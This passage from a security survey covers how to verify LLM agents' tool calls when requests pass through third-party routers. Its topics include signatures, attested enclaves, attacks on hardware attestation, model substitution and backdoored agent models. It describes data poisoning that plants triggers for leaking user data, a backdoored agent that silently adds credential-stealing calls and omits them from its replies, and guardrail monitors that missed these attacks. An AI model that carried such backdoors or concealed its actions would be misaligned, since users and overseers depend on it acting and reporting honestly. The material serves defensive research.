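The provider can't sign a complete response until the model has finished it, but a client might want to start the first tool call while the model is still generating the second. AEX allows this with a hash chain like the one for logs, but with the pieces of the stream as its entries. If r is the request hash and Cᵢ is the i-th piece, a simplified version of the chain is

k₀ = H(r)

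kᵢ = H(kᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(i ‖ Cᵢ))

The provider signs the last value and can also sign an intermediate value kᵢ, called a checkpoint. A valid checkpoint proves that everything up to that point is intact.

A checkpoint doesn't guarantee that the rest of the response will arrive. Suppose the first call stops a database and the second restarts it. A router could deliver the first call with a valid checkpoint and then cut the connection. AEX has a separate status for a stream that ends this way, but by then the database is down. It is safer to run nothing until the final signature arrives. This adds little delay when a response contains one call, since the client needs the complete arguments before it can run the call anyway.

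Flores uses two signatures for a stream. The first comes before any content and covers the provider, the model and the request hash, so the client can refuse a response from the wrong provider before displaying it. The second covers the content. The client must also refuse anything that arrives after the second signature, because otherwise a router could append a forged call to a correctly signed response.

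### Routers that convert formats

Reordering fields or changing the spacing would invalidate a signature over the raw bytes, so Luo et al. and Guan each put the data into a standard form before hashing it.

Converting between providers' formats is harder. Anthropic's format gives a tool's arguments as a nested object, whereas OpenAI's chat format gives them as a string containing JSON. The stop reason is "tool_use" in Anthropic's format and "tool_calls" in OpenAI's. A standard form would have to map both versions to the same value, and too loose a mapping might treat two different commands as equal. Luo and colleagues tested reordered fields and changed spacing, but not format conversion or the reassembly of streamed pieces, so their result of zero false rejections doesn't cover these cases.

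Under AEX, a router that converts a response can add a signed receipt linking the provider's original output to the new version. The client has to trust that router, because AEX doesn't prove that the conversion was correct. A dishonest router could issue a receipt for a forged call. The receipt would be useful evidence, but only after the command had run.

A client that executes commands would be safer if the router forwarded the provider's signed response unchanged and the format were converted on the user's machine. The router could still handle billing and choose the provider.

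### Missing signatures and false keys

A router can delete a signature, so signing doesn't protect a client that accepts unsigned responses. To reject them, the client has to know in advance, from a source the router can't change, that the provider signs every response.

Luo and colleagues pin each route's policy and public key by storing them in the shim. Verification then fails if a relay strips or forges the signature, claims that the route doesn't use signatures, or switches to an unpinned model. The relay can still refuse to forward traffic, but the user would notice the outage.

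Flores has the provider publish its policy in DNS under its own domain. If the lookup fails, the client uses the policy in a separately signed register of providers rather than assuming that signing is optional. AEX lets a client mark a signature as required, but that request passes through the router, so the client must still reject an unsigned answer itself.

The client also needs the provider's genuine public key. Luo and colleagues' shim can fetch it directly from the provider over TLS. If all traffic must pass through the relay, the key comes with the shim's software instead, but this fails if the relay's operator also supplies the shim. Flores publishes a hash of the provider's keys in DNS, so an attacker would need to control both the register and the provider's domain to substitute keys.

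*llm-sign*, an open-source library, puts the provider's certificate in the response and checks it against the certificate authorities that the user's computer already trusts. This is convenient, but the client must also check that the certificate names the intended provider, because a router's operator can easily get a valid certificate for the router's own domain.

An attacker who stole a provider's private key could forge calls to all of that provider's customers. The second LiteLLM compromise, in which the project's own pipeline signed a malicious release, suggests how an attacker might do this without copying the key. Flores lets a provider declare a key compromised, which invalidates every signature made with it, and recommends that clients treat their copy of the register as expired after an hour.

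### Text outside the signature

Luo and colleagues leave the text shown to the user unsigned because signing it caused false rejections whenever a relay reformatted it. A router can therefore attach a misleading explanation to a genuine command. It could also add a sentence asking the developer to paste PLACEHOLDER-COMMAND into their own terminal, and no check on tool calls would catch this request.

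Some agents run code that the model writes in the body of its response, as CaMeL's planner does. For these agents, Luo and colleagues say that κ must include that code.

Flores's draft has the opposite gap. Its two examples of how to sign streamed responses in common formats cover only the text for the user. A provider that adopted either one unchanged would sign the text but leave the tool call open to forgery. Flores states this limit and expects providers that want to sign tool calls to publish a further specification.

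### Altered requests

A router can also change the request instead of the response, for example by adding an instruction to install PLACEHOLDER-PACKAGE. If the model follows the instruction, an honest provider still puts a genuine signature on the harmful call.

The client can detect the change because the provider signs a hash of the request it received, which the client compares with the hash of the request it sent. With sign-c, the gateway can reject the altered request before it reaches the model. This works only if the hash covers everything that influences the model, including the messages, the tool definitions and any system prompt. Luo and colleagues specify what κ keeps from a response but don't list what it keeps from a request.

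A strict comparison would also reject changes made by honest routers, which may add safety instructions or retrieved documents. Flores therefore requires the client to report a mismatch but not to refuse the response. That is too weak for an agent in high-autonomy mode, where the command could run before anyone reads the report.

AEX lets the client choose which fields the router may change. The request in the build example has no system prompt, so if the client binds "messages", "tools" and "system", AEX records that "system" was absent. The router could then add a tracking number without causing a mismatch, but adding a system prompt would cause one.

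A router could still influence the result without altering the request, by sending it many times and choosing which signed answer to deliver. If the model makes a damaging mistake 0.1% of the time, 1,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. Every answer would have the right nonce and request hash. The provider could prevent this by answering each nonce only once. Flores requires clients to use a new nonce for every retry, but doesn't require providers to reject a repeated one.

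### Adoption by providers

No published evidence shows a major provider signing tool calls in a way that clients can check. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues found none, and in August, Flores knew of no provider that signed its responses.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey of technical measures for AI governance, seems to disagree, since it counts two of four vendors as offering signatures for tool calls. Its example from Anthropic is a signature on thinking blocks, which contain the model's reasoning. That signature lets Anthropic's own API check a block when the client sends it back. According to Airia's company blog post *your ai gateway is a skeleton key*, Anthropic doesn't sign text or tool calls, and OpenAI doesn't sign its responses. A router could therefore forward a signed thinking block unchanged and rewrite the tool call that follows it. *Beyond Training* also reports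 that OpenAI's strict tool-use setting checks only structure, and that Amazon's Bedrock service logs activity without signing individual calls.

Luo and colleagues argue that a provider could start signing on its own, because it needs only a key pair and one signature per response, and its users gain protection immediately. The main obstacle may be incentives, because a provider that sells direct access has limited reason to make other companies' routers safer. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that workable defences must suit the incentives of users, routers and providers, and proposes introducing them in phases that each bring an immediate benefit. Xie and colleagues avoid relying on providers by running the router in attested hardware.

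### Standards work

HTTP Message Signatures already gives providers a standard way to sign a complete response. Flores explains that it works poorly for streaming because the signature has to follow the content, in a part of the HTTP message that often doesn't reach the client's software.

Luo and colleagues propose a response header, X-Model-Signature, containing a signature over H(κ(c)). As described, the signature does not cover the session, the turn or the request hash, so a router could replay a signed call in another conversation. A standard based on this header would need to include those values, as sign-c does.

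Several individuals have submitted proposals, called Internet-Drafts, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. A draft has no official standing and expires after six months unless its author renews it. Flores's draft has working client software, tested with a mock provider, but nobody operates the register it depends on. *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026) includes signed tool calls, which by its own account were in production use by June 2026.

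Other drafts address related problems. *AI Attestation Receipts* (Chueayen, 2026) defines signed records of model decisions that a reviewer can check later without contacting the issuer. In *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), the agent signs a record when it uses a tool, so an agent that ran a forged call would produce a valid receipt for it. *Tool-Use Binding* (2026) would require separate authority for each call before the client runs it. This could limit a forged call but would not show who wrote it.

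## Routers that run inside attested hardware

Provider signatures protect users only once providers adopt them. AEGIS, a prototype Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, requires no change by the provider. It moves the part of the router that handles unencrypted text into a hardware enclave, which the router's operator can't see into. The operator still manages accounts, billing and the choice of provider.

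### Enclaves, measurements and attestation

A hardware enclave is an isolated part of a computer that the rest of the machine can't read or change, even if an attacker controls the operating system. AEGIS uses Nitro Enclaves from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each enclave is a small virtual machine created from part of a rented server, called the host. It has no network connection or permanent storage of its own and communicates only with the host, through a local socket.

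A remote user can't tell from isolation alone which program is running. The platform therefore computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software image loaded into the enclave. If the operator changes one line of the relay's code, the measurement changes.

Remote attestation lets a remote user verify an enclave's measurement. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, the enclave requests a signed document containing its measurement from the Nitro hypervisor, the software that separates the virtual machines on a server. The user checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. If the operator started the enclave in debug mode, the measurements are all zeros and the user should reject them.

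Attestation proves which code is running. A malicious router in a genuine enclave would still produce a valid attestation, so the user also needs to know what the measured code does.

### One request through AEGIS

Suppose the developer with the failing build uses an AEGIS router. The operator has published the relay's source code, the build instructions and the resulting measurement in a signed manifest, and has entered the manifest in a public append-only log. Before using the router, the client does the following:

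1. It reviews the source code, or has a coding agent review it.
2. It builds the image from that source and confirms that the measurement matches the manifest.
3. It checks the operator's signature and the log entry, and confirms that the log still agrees with the last version it saw.
4. It stores, or pins, the measurement, m*.

The log makes it difficult for the operator to give one client a special version that nobody else can inspect.

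The developer points the agent at a sidecar, a small program on the developer's own machine. The sidecar opens a TLS session with the enclave and sends it a fresh nonce, n. The enclave returns an attestation containing its measurement m, a nonce n′ and a hash h of its TLS certificate. The sidecar verifies the signature, rejects debug mode and requires

m = m*, n′ = n and h = H(certificate)

The certificate check ties the attestation to this connection. Without it, the host could end the TLS session itself and pass along a genuine attestation from an enclave running next to it. If any check fails, the sidecar sends nothing. Otherwise, it sends the request and the developer's gateway credential, and the enclave takes these steps:

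1. It decrypts the request and gives the host the gateway credential and some labels, such as the model's name, but none of the conversation.
2. The host checks the credential, picks a provider account, and returns that account's credential and the name of a destination.
3. The enclave looks up the name in a list built into its image. If the name isn't there, it refuses the request.
4. It opens a TLS session to the listed provider, swaps the gateway credential for the provider's and forwards the body of the request unchanged.
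5. It returns the response byte for byte, then reports the token counts, status and response time to the host for billing.

The host can see that the developer used example-model and how many tokens the exchange took. It can't read `npm install example-package` or append PLACEHOLDER-COMMAND to it, because the command is encrypted whenever it passes through the host, and TLS detects any change.

TLS protects each piece of a streamed response as it arrives, so a client can run the first tool call before the response is complete without risk of tampering. The host can still cut the connection between two calls, as in the earlier database example, but the client would notice the missing end marker.

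This design limits the damage if malicious code gets into the rest of the router. A compromised package, such as LiteLLM's, could still steal provider keys from the host, but it couldn't read conversations or rewrite tool calls unless it also got into the measured relay.

### The integrity guarantee

The guarantee is that, except with negligible probability, the provider receives the request the client sent and the client accepts only the response the provider returned, however the host behaves. The host can still make a request fail.

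Let b be the request the client sends and b′ the one the provider receives. Let r be the provider's response and r′ the one the client accepts. Xie and colleagues prove that

Pr[b′ ≠ b or r′ ≠ r] ≤ ε_exec + ε_client + ε_provider

Each term is the probability that an attacker defeats one assumption:

- **ε_exec:** the hardware runs the loaded program faithfully.
- **ε_client:** the channel between the client and the enclave is secure.
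- **ε_provider:** the channel between the enclave and the provider is secure.

The proof also assumes that the loaded program forwards requests and responses unchanged and sends the end marker only when the provider has finished. Under these conditions, a message can change only if the program misbehaves or someone breaks one of the two channels. The probability of a change is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of these events.

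This bound takes it for granted that the enclave is running the audited program. A second result limits the probability that the client's plain text reaches any other program to

ε_attest + ε_hash + ε_sign

These terms cover forging an attestation, finding two images with the same measurement, and forging the operator's signature. The result also assumes that building the same source always gives the same image.

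Each ε is tiny if its assumption holds, but the mathematics doesn't estimate how likely the assumption is to fail. If someone discovers how to forge attestations on a platform, ε_attest there could be close to 1. The guarantee also assumes an honest provider, so AEGIS would deliver a provider's malicious call unchanged.

### What the tests found

Xie and colleagues tried all four attack classes from the study of 428 routers (ordinary payload injection, package substitution, conditional delivery and secret exfiltration). All four succeeded on a plain router, and AEGIS blocked them all. The tests check whether the host has the access each attack needs, so they don't give a detection rate. AEGIS doesn't have to recognise a substituted package name, because the host can't substitute one.

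The host can choose among three approved destinations for each request, which gives it at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of influence over where the request goes. A capture of the host's network traffic during a streamed response contained only encrypted data. An automated tool confirmed all the intended security properties in a formal model of the protocol. Removing any one of six checks from the model broke at least one property.

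For a small request, the relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 milliseconds for the same relay without the enclave. The extra 2 milliseconds are negligible beside a model call of about a second. Large requests add more delay because every byte has to cross into the enclave and back out. The total overhead was 52 milliseconds for a 1-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for 4 megabytes. Opening an attested session took another 12 milliseconds.

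#### Can users audit the relay?

AEGIS's trusted relay has 851 lines of code in five files. On a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the nearest open-source alternative has 10,434. AEGIS is smaller partly because it doesn't convert between providers' formats, log conversations or rewrite requests. A company that filters or records prompts at its gateway would have to do that elsewhere, for example on the developer's machine.

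To test whether a coding agent could do the audit, the researchers planted ten separate faults in a minimal version of the code. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Neither reported a fault in the clean version. Codex missed a mismatch in the destination's host and path, and a fault that let the host control the model named in the request. Ten faults are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. The 95% exact confidence intervals are 69% to 100% for Claude Code and 44% to 97% for Codex.

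The researchers call this a pilot and don't claim it proves an audit complete. A malicious author needs to get only one fault through, and would probably hide it better than the planted test faults were hidden. The toolkit, base image and build tools are also outside the 851 lines, so the user relies on others to check them.

Like any reviewing model, the auditing agent needs a connection that bypasses the router. The user should also get the sidecar from a source other than the operator, since a sidecar that skips the checks would send plain text to anyone.

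### Receipts and other attested services

Some attested gateways sign each response so that the client can verify it on arrival. OpenGradient's *Verify Attestation* lets users paste the signature details from a response into a web page to confirm that it came from an approved enclave. These signatures are useful evidence in a dispute, and AEGIS doesn't produce anything comparable. But a developer who checks the signature after the agent has run a tampered command learns about it too late to stop it, and a fake router will already have read the prompt.

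The service described in OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* doesn't fully fit this verify-after-receipt category, where Xie and colleagues put OpenGradient's gateway. The client encrypts its request with a key from a public registry, which accepts a key only after checking the enclave's attestation, so the client has some assurance before it sends anything. The Python software holds back the whole response until it has verified the signature, so an agent that uses it can't act on a forged call before the check. Xie and colleagues consulted the gateway's code in May 2026, and the service may have changed since.

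The two designs still differ in whom the client trusts. An AEGIS client checks the live enclave against code the client has audited. An OpenGradient client relies on the registry's administrators to approve the code, and on a much larger program that handles the plaintext. OpenGradient's signature proves what the enclave returned, but not that the enclave passed on the provider's response unchanged.

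Other services run the model itself in attested hardware. Xie and colleagues list Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Tinfoil and Edgeless Systems' Privatemode as examples. The client can verify the system before sending a prompt, but can use only the models the service hosts.

| Option | What the client checks | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | The live enclave, before sending | Format conversion, and logging or filtering in the router |
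| OpenGradient's private mode | A registered key before sending, then a signature before using the response | Acting on a streamed response before it is complete |
| Attested model hosting | The hosting system, before sending | Models that the service doesn't host |
| Direct provider access | The provider's TLS certificate | The router's functions |

#### Connecting directly to the provider

Direct access removes the router, so the user no longer needs to trust an enclave, relay code or a registry. The user still has to trust the provider, as they did with a router. If response integrity is the only concern, direct access is the best of these options.

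A user who connects directly needs a separate account and key for each provider and loses the router's other functions, such as automatic switching and spending caps. Where direct access is available, users could also send ordinary questions through a router and use a direct connection for agents in high-autonomy mode.

### Attacks on the hardware

Xie and colleagues assume that the platform's attestation is sound, and they exclude physical attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing. Recent attacks have broken attestation on Intel and AMD processors, which many other attested services use.

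#### Attacks that need physical access

Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe TEE.fail in *Poster*. The attack uses a device placed between the processor and its memory, which they built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. With it, they extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose security status was up to date, then signed false attestations for programs running outside any enclave. An LLM front end built with Phala Network's dstack toolkit passed attestation this way while running without hardware protection.

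In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues presented a device that silently discards writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. They used it to forge attestations on Intel's system for confidential virtual machines. The device costs under $200 and has a more limited effect on AMD, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

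Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms that such physical attacks are out of scope. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. A router operator who owns the server can install such a device, whereas one who rents a server in a guarded data centre normally can't. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify where the hardware is, which would help clients tell the two apart.

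#### Attacks by software alone

Three attacks published in 2026 let a malicious host forge attestations on AMD's SEV-SNP, which is meant to protect virtual machines from the hypervisor. ETH Zurich researchers disclosed the first, Fabricked, in April, and it worked every time in their tests (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*). XCA's *Mior* (2026) misdirects the security processor's memory traffic while the machine starts, leaving important protections switched off. The Hacker News reports that AMD issued firmware for Mior in August and planned to give server makers a further update in December.

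Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, called Milan, derives its attestation keys. In simplified form, the processor starts with a root seed s₂₅₅ and repeatedly hashes it:

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware version v receives a key based on sᵥ. Old firmware can't reverse the hash to get a newer version's key, so a flaw in an old version shouldn't endanger later ones. But an attacker with s₂₅₅ can compute the key for every version and forge an attestation that the machine has the latest security fixes.

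*StackWarp* describes a different software attack, which can recover a private key from an SEV-SNP virtual machine if the processor runs two threads on each core.

An operator who can forge attestations could run an ordinary plaintext router, present the audited relay's measurement, and pass all of the sidecar's checks. These attacks require control of the physical server's hypervisor or firmware, which renting a virtual machine doesn't normally provide.

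#### What this means for Nitro

None of these publications reports an attack on Nitro Enclaves, the platform AEGIS uses. Nitro has a different weakness, which is that it relies on its hypervisor for isolation. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), an analysis by the security company Trail of Bits, states that users must trust this hypervisor. AWS says its operators have no way to access customers' virtual machines, but the router's users have to trust that claim. AEGIS thus replaces trust in the router's operator with trust in a large cloud company, which many users would consider an improvement.

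Trail of Bits also warns that an enclave may share part of the processor's cache with its host, which might let the host infer secrets from patterns of memory use. It is uncertain whether this attack works on Nitro. In the AEGIS tests, the enclave had one of the server's eight processor cores, so it may well have shared this cache. A leaked session key would let the host read and alter traffic. The operator could reserve a whole processor for the enclave, but this is expensive, and clients would benefit only if the attestation showed it.

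SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of binding attestation to TLS, and none prevented an attacker from diverting a connection to a compromised machine. The article names Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast, but not AEGIS. AEGIS could be exposed to a similar attack, because the pinned measurement identifies the relay's code and not the machine running it. An attacker who extracted the keys from one genuine enclave might be able to make that machine stand in for others running the same code.

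### Leaks and gaps outside the enclave

AEGIS hides the content of messages but not their size or timing, which threatens privacy but not response integrity. The host can see when each encrypted piece of a streamed response passes and roughly how long it is. Earlier research that Xie and colleagues cite reconstructed text from such patterns. A router's operator is well placed to do this because it handles every connection and can generate training examples with the router's own provider accounts. The relay could pad messages to a uniform size, and the host couldn't turn this off without changing the measurement, but the prototype doesn't pad them.

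Certificate authorities, which issue TLS certificates, are a risk to integrity. The enclave accepts any certificate for the provider's name from a public authority, so an attacker who tricked or compromised one authority could obtain a false certificate and impersonate the provider. Direct connections normally have this weakness too, but here the host carries all of the enclave's network traffic, so a dishonest operator with a false certificate would already be in position to use it. The enclave could accept only the provider's known key, but after each key change, requests would fail until the operator rebuilt the image and published a new measurement.

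AEGIS's guarantee also extends only to the first service it forwards a request to. One of the three services in the tests was OpenRouter, itself a router. AEGIS would pass OpenRouter's responses to the client unchanged, including any tool call that OpenRouter or a router behind it had altered. Xie and colleagues suggest that an enclave could require attestation from the next router before forwarding a request, but they haven't built this.

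## When the provider or the model is the attacker

Signatures and attested relays protect a response after it leaves the provider. They don't help if the provider, or someone who has broken into its systems, writes the tool call, or if an honest provider runs a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions). A provider that secretly serves a different model from the one it advertises falls between these cases.

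### Origin and intent

In the notation of Luo and colleagues, auth_S(c) = 1 if the model S produced the tool call c. A user who requests task u also needs the call to be safe for that task, which can be written safe(c, u) = 1. Neither condition implies the other. A call may be safe even though auth_S(c) = 0, for example when a router corrects a package name that the model got wrong. If a backdoored model produces PLACEHOLDER-COMMAND, the call is unsafe even though auth_S(c) = 1.

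| Case | Provider's signature | Attested relay | Attested model hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider writes a malicious call | Valid | Delivers the call unchanged | Detects this if the measurement covers the code that wrote the call |
| Provider serves another model | Valid | Delivers the call unchanged | Detects this if the measurement covers the model's weights |
| Honest provider runs a backdoored model | Valid | Delivers the call unchanged | Doesn't detect this |

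In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) divides an agent into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. This is true of signatures, which can't detect a fault in the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). But few attacks are confined to one layer. A backdoor has to produce a tool call to do damage, and the client can inspect that call.

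### A malicious or breached provider

Most providers have good reason not to send malicious calls, since they could lose their customers if anyone found out. An intruder in a provider's systems has less to lose and could reach all of the provider's customers at once.

After a break-in, a signature's value depends on which machines the intruder controls. If the provider signs responses right beside the model and the intruder controls only a gateway further along, the signature exposes any change to the response, as it would with an outside router. It does not expose forged calls if the intruder controls the model's server or the signing system. The intruder might also add an instruction to the request after the provider has computed the request hash. The genuine model would then write the harmful call, and both the hash and the signature would be valid.

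A provider can also target specific accounts. If it sent malicious calls to only one company, testers with other accounts would never receive them.

Signatures still have some use here, because the user can keep a signed response as proof that the provider sent the command. But the provider could blame a mistake by the model, and the signature wouldn't show whether that was true.

### Services that misstate their model

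In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested whether "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of model access, serve the models they advertise. They searched the code published with papers from two AI conferences, followed the addresses in it to other projects, and found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They excluded services such as OpenRouter that disclose where they send requests.

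Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested 24 endpoints, covering eight models on each of three popular services. They identified the models with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. At 11 endpoints (45.8%), the answers matched a model other than the one advertised. At another three, they matched the advertised model, but unusually poorly. Two services selling GPT-5 gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of these charged the official GPT-5 price.

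To check the method, Zhang and colleagues built three honest endpoints and three that served a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the 11 mismatches. A few of the mismatches are still doubtful. Two endpoints advertised a small OpenAI model but matched a larger one. A service would gain little from secretly serving a larger model, and the check didn't cover either of the advertised models.

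A second method, Model Equality Testing, checks whether an endpoint's answers have the same statistical distribution as the official ones. It found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. A difference doesn't show which model answered, and hidden instructions added by the service could also cause one.

The right model can also perform badly. On medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API but only about 37% through each of the three services, although its fingerprint matched at all three. The researchers suggest the services may have reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A higher price did not predict better accuracy.

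The study is good evidence that some of these endpoints served a substitute model. As the researchers acknowledge, a fingerprint can't prove which model ran or that an operator meant to deceive anyone, and the results don't extend to the other 14 services.

### How substitution changes tool calls

A substitute model can harm an agent even if nobody intends it to. A developer may let an agent run commands unsupervised because one particular model has a good record. A weaker model in its place could misspell a package name, or delete files where the advertised model would have asked first. It may also be more vulnerable to prompt injection.

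Safety results may not carry over either. When Zhang and colleagues tried to trick models into giving harmful answers, the services' scores were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the official ones. These tests measured text, not tool calls, but they suggest that a model's published safety results don't reliably predict how an unverified endpoint will behave.

Direct evidence about tools comes from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, who offered models several tools that would do the same job, such as three for creating a calendar entry. They used 20 such situations, ran each 50 times and recorded which tool the model chose. If φ_P and φ_S list the shares of each choice for the advertised model and the service, the difference between them is

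T = ‖φ_P − φ_S‖²

The test distinguished the two models in each of the 630 possible pairs among 36 models, and never flagged a model as different from itself. This suggests that swapping the model tends to change an agent's actions, at least when several tools would work.

Tool choices are also less sensitive to hidden instructions than text is. When Wang and colleagues added a system prompt to five small models, their test raised a false alarm in one of 15 cases, compared with 10 of 15 for Model Equality Testing. Some of the 40 differences that Zhang and colleagues found could therefore come from added instructions.

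#### Substituting only some requests

A service can save money with less risk of detection by using the substitute for only a fraction ε of requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. If the substitute's tool choices are φ_R, the auditor sees a mixture:

φ_S = (1 − ε)φ_P + εφ_R

Apart from sampling noise, the difference is then

T = ε²‖φ_P − φ_R‖²

Halving the share of substituted requests cuts the signal to a quarter. Wang and colleagues' measurements fit this well. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o on every request, T was 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. With no substitution, it was 0.75 × 10⁻⁵, the noise level. For substitution on half of the requests, the formula predicts about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, and they measured 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Their test did not detect substitution at that level, so a developer whose agent makes 200 calls a day could get 100 responses from the wrong model.

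More test requests would help, but the auditor also needs trusted access to the genuine model. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest services may run the same model in different ways, so an auditor who compares an endpoint with only one reference copy can mistake an ordinary technical choice for substitution. None of these tests can show that the next tool call is genuine, because they only estimate how an endpoint behaves on average.

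### Backdoored agent models

Companies often build an agent by fine-tuning a published model, which means training it further on recorded examples of agents doing similar work. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied three ways an attacker could use this process to plant a backdoor. The attacker can add poisoned examples to the training data, publish a base model that already contains a backdoor, or place hostile text where an agent will read it while the training examples are being recorded.

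The last method doesn't require access to the training data. Developers often train a new model on recorded examples of a stronger "teacher" model's actions. If a web page or tool result causes the teacher to take a harmful action, the recording may end up in the training set, and the new model learns to repeat the action.

The experiments used customer service agents on τ-bench and web-browsing agents on WebArena. The harmful action was sending a user's private information to the attacker's server. The trigger was text that the agent would read during its work.

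| Where the poison enters | Poisoned examples | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 100 (2.5%) on τ-bench; 454 (1%) on WebArena | 97.1%; 99.1% |
| Base model, followed by clean training | 50% of the base model's examples on τ-bench; 25% on WebArena | Over 90%; 100% |
| Environment where the teacher works | 200 (5%) on τ-bench; 1,242 (2.3%) on WebArena | 100%; 91.7% |

The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent took the harmful action once the trigger was present, not how often a user would encounter a trigger. On τ-bench, the attack's success rate jumped from 1% with 80 poisoned examples to 97.1% with 100.

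In the environment attack, the trigger was the same text that had tricked the teacher. Before the poisoned training, this text already worked as ordinary prompt injection, but in only 17% of cases on τ-bench and 41% on WebArena.

The base models were heavily poisoned, so their backdoors may have been harder to remove than lighter ones. But a backdoor from 5% poisoned data also survived reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent only for finishing clean tasks. The agent's success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the trigger still worked 99.6% of the time. The backdoored agent could both finish its task and leak the data, so the reward did not discourage leaking.

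#### Defences that failed

Boisvert and colleagues screened the training data with four guardrail models, which look for harmful content. When the attacker had poisoned the data directly, none caught more than 7.8% of the malicious examples, and the one that caught 7.8% also flagged 51.8% of the clean examples. One guardrail caught 69.3% of the malicious WebArena examples from the environment attack with no false alarms, but the examples it missed would still have been enough to plant a backdoor.

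Two guardrails that monitored the agent as it ran also did little. With either one running, the environment attack's trigger still worked every time on τ-bench and at least 84.6% of the time on WebArena.

The Watch the Weights defence looks for unusual activity in the parts of the model that fine-tuning changed. It detected every attack, but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena samples. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the data they used as a baseline for normal activity, so better data might reduce them.

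A rule that blocks unknown servers would have stopped this leak, whatever the model had learned. But the researchers note that a backdoor could instead delete data, change permissions or send information through an approved service.

#### Later results

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to add a credential-stealing call beside the legitimate one when a certain condition held. The extra call appeared in at least 99.6% of requests that met the condition, and in the main tests no reply mentioned it. The model learned to leave it out from training replies that didn't mention the call, and was never rewarded for doing so.

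The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, so adding clean data doesn't weaken the attack. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and most attempts needed about 1,000 or more. This threshold is several times higher than the one on τ-bench, so neither number is a safe limit for other models.

Standard safety benchmarks didn't distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones, but three other methods did:

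- **Checking each call before it runs:** A small classifier flagged suspicious calls, and a second model compared the most serious ones with the user's request. Together they caught every malicious call and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, or three or four false alarms a day for an agent making 200 calls.
- **Sampling at high temperature:** This setting makes a model's output more random. At the highest setting, the backdoored models produced the malicious call on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts. A clean model never did in 12,000 attempts.
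- **Comparing weights:** The backdoored models had moved further from the original model than a clean model trained in the same way. An auditor needs to know the training recipe to make this comparison.

The first result looks far better than the guardrail results in *Malice in Agentland*, but every malicious call in that test contained the same upload command, which may have been unusually easy to recognise. Pallakonda and colleagues also tested only one trigger and two sizes of one model family.

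*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) suggests that the problem isn't limited to this design. It describes fine-tuned agents that retrieve stored user information and leak it through tool calls.

### Running the model locally

Client-side policies and sandboxes apply even when the provider or the model is hostile, but they still miss harmful actions that the task permits. A user can reduce the remaining risk by running an open model on their own hardware, because no provider can then alter the model's calls, target one customer or switch models after a test.

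Network limits also protect more, because the agent's command output no longer has to go to a remote endpoint. A sandbox that blocks outside connections can keep that output, including any secrets in it, on the machine. But a backdoored model could still damage files or write a security flaw into the project.

Running weights that someone has audited would be safer still, but current audits can't certify that a model has no backdoor. A matching hash proves only that the user has the same file as the auditor. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that many people download compressed copies made by third parties, who could add a backdoor. Users should therefore check the hash of the exact file they run, or compress the audited model themselves. They can do none of this with models such as Claude, whose weights are not public.

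### Comparing independent models

Users who need a remote model could send the same task to two models from different providers and look for disagreement. The simplest rule would run a tool call only if both models propose exactly the same one, but honest models often disagree. For the failing build, a model might reasonably do any of these next:

1. Run `npm install example-package`.
2. Add example-package to the project's list of dependencies, then install everything on the list.
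3. Read that list first to see which version the project expects.

Suppose one model chooses these with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If pᵢ and qᵢ are their probabilities for option i, the probability that they agree is

Σ pᵢqᵢ = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.29

The rule would reject 71% of honest turns. Even two runs of the first model would agree only 54% of the time, because model output is partly random. They would agree on ten such turns in a row about 0.2% of the time. Real commands can also differ in spelling, order and optional settings, which would make exact agreement even rarer.

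A more practical check would compare effects. The client could let each model finish the task in its own disposable copy of the project, then list the packages added, the files changed and the hosts and accounts contacted. If E_A and E_B are the two lists, the user would review the effects that only one model produced:

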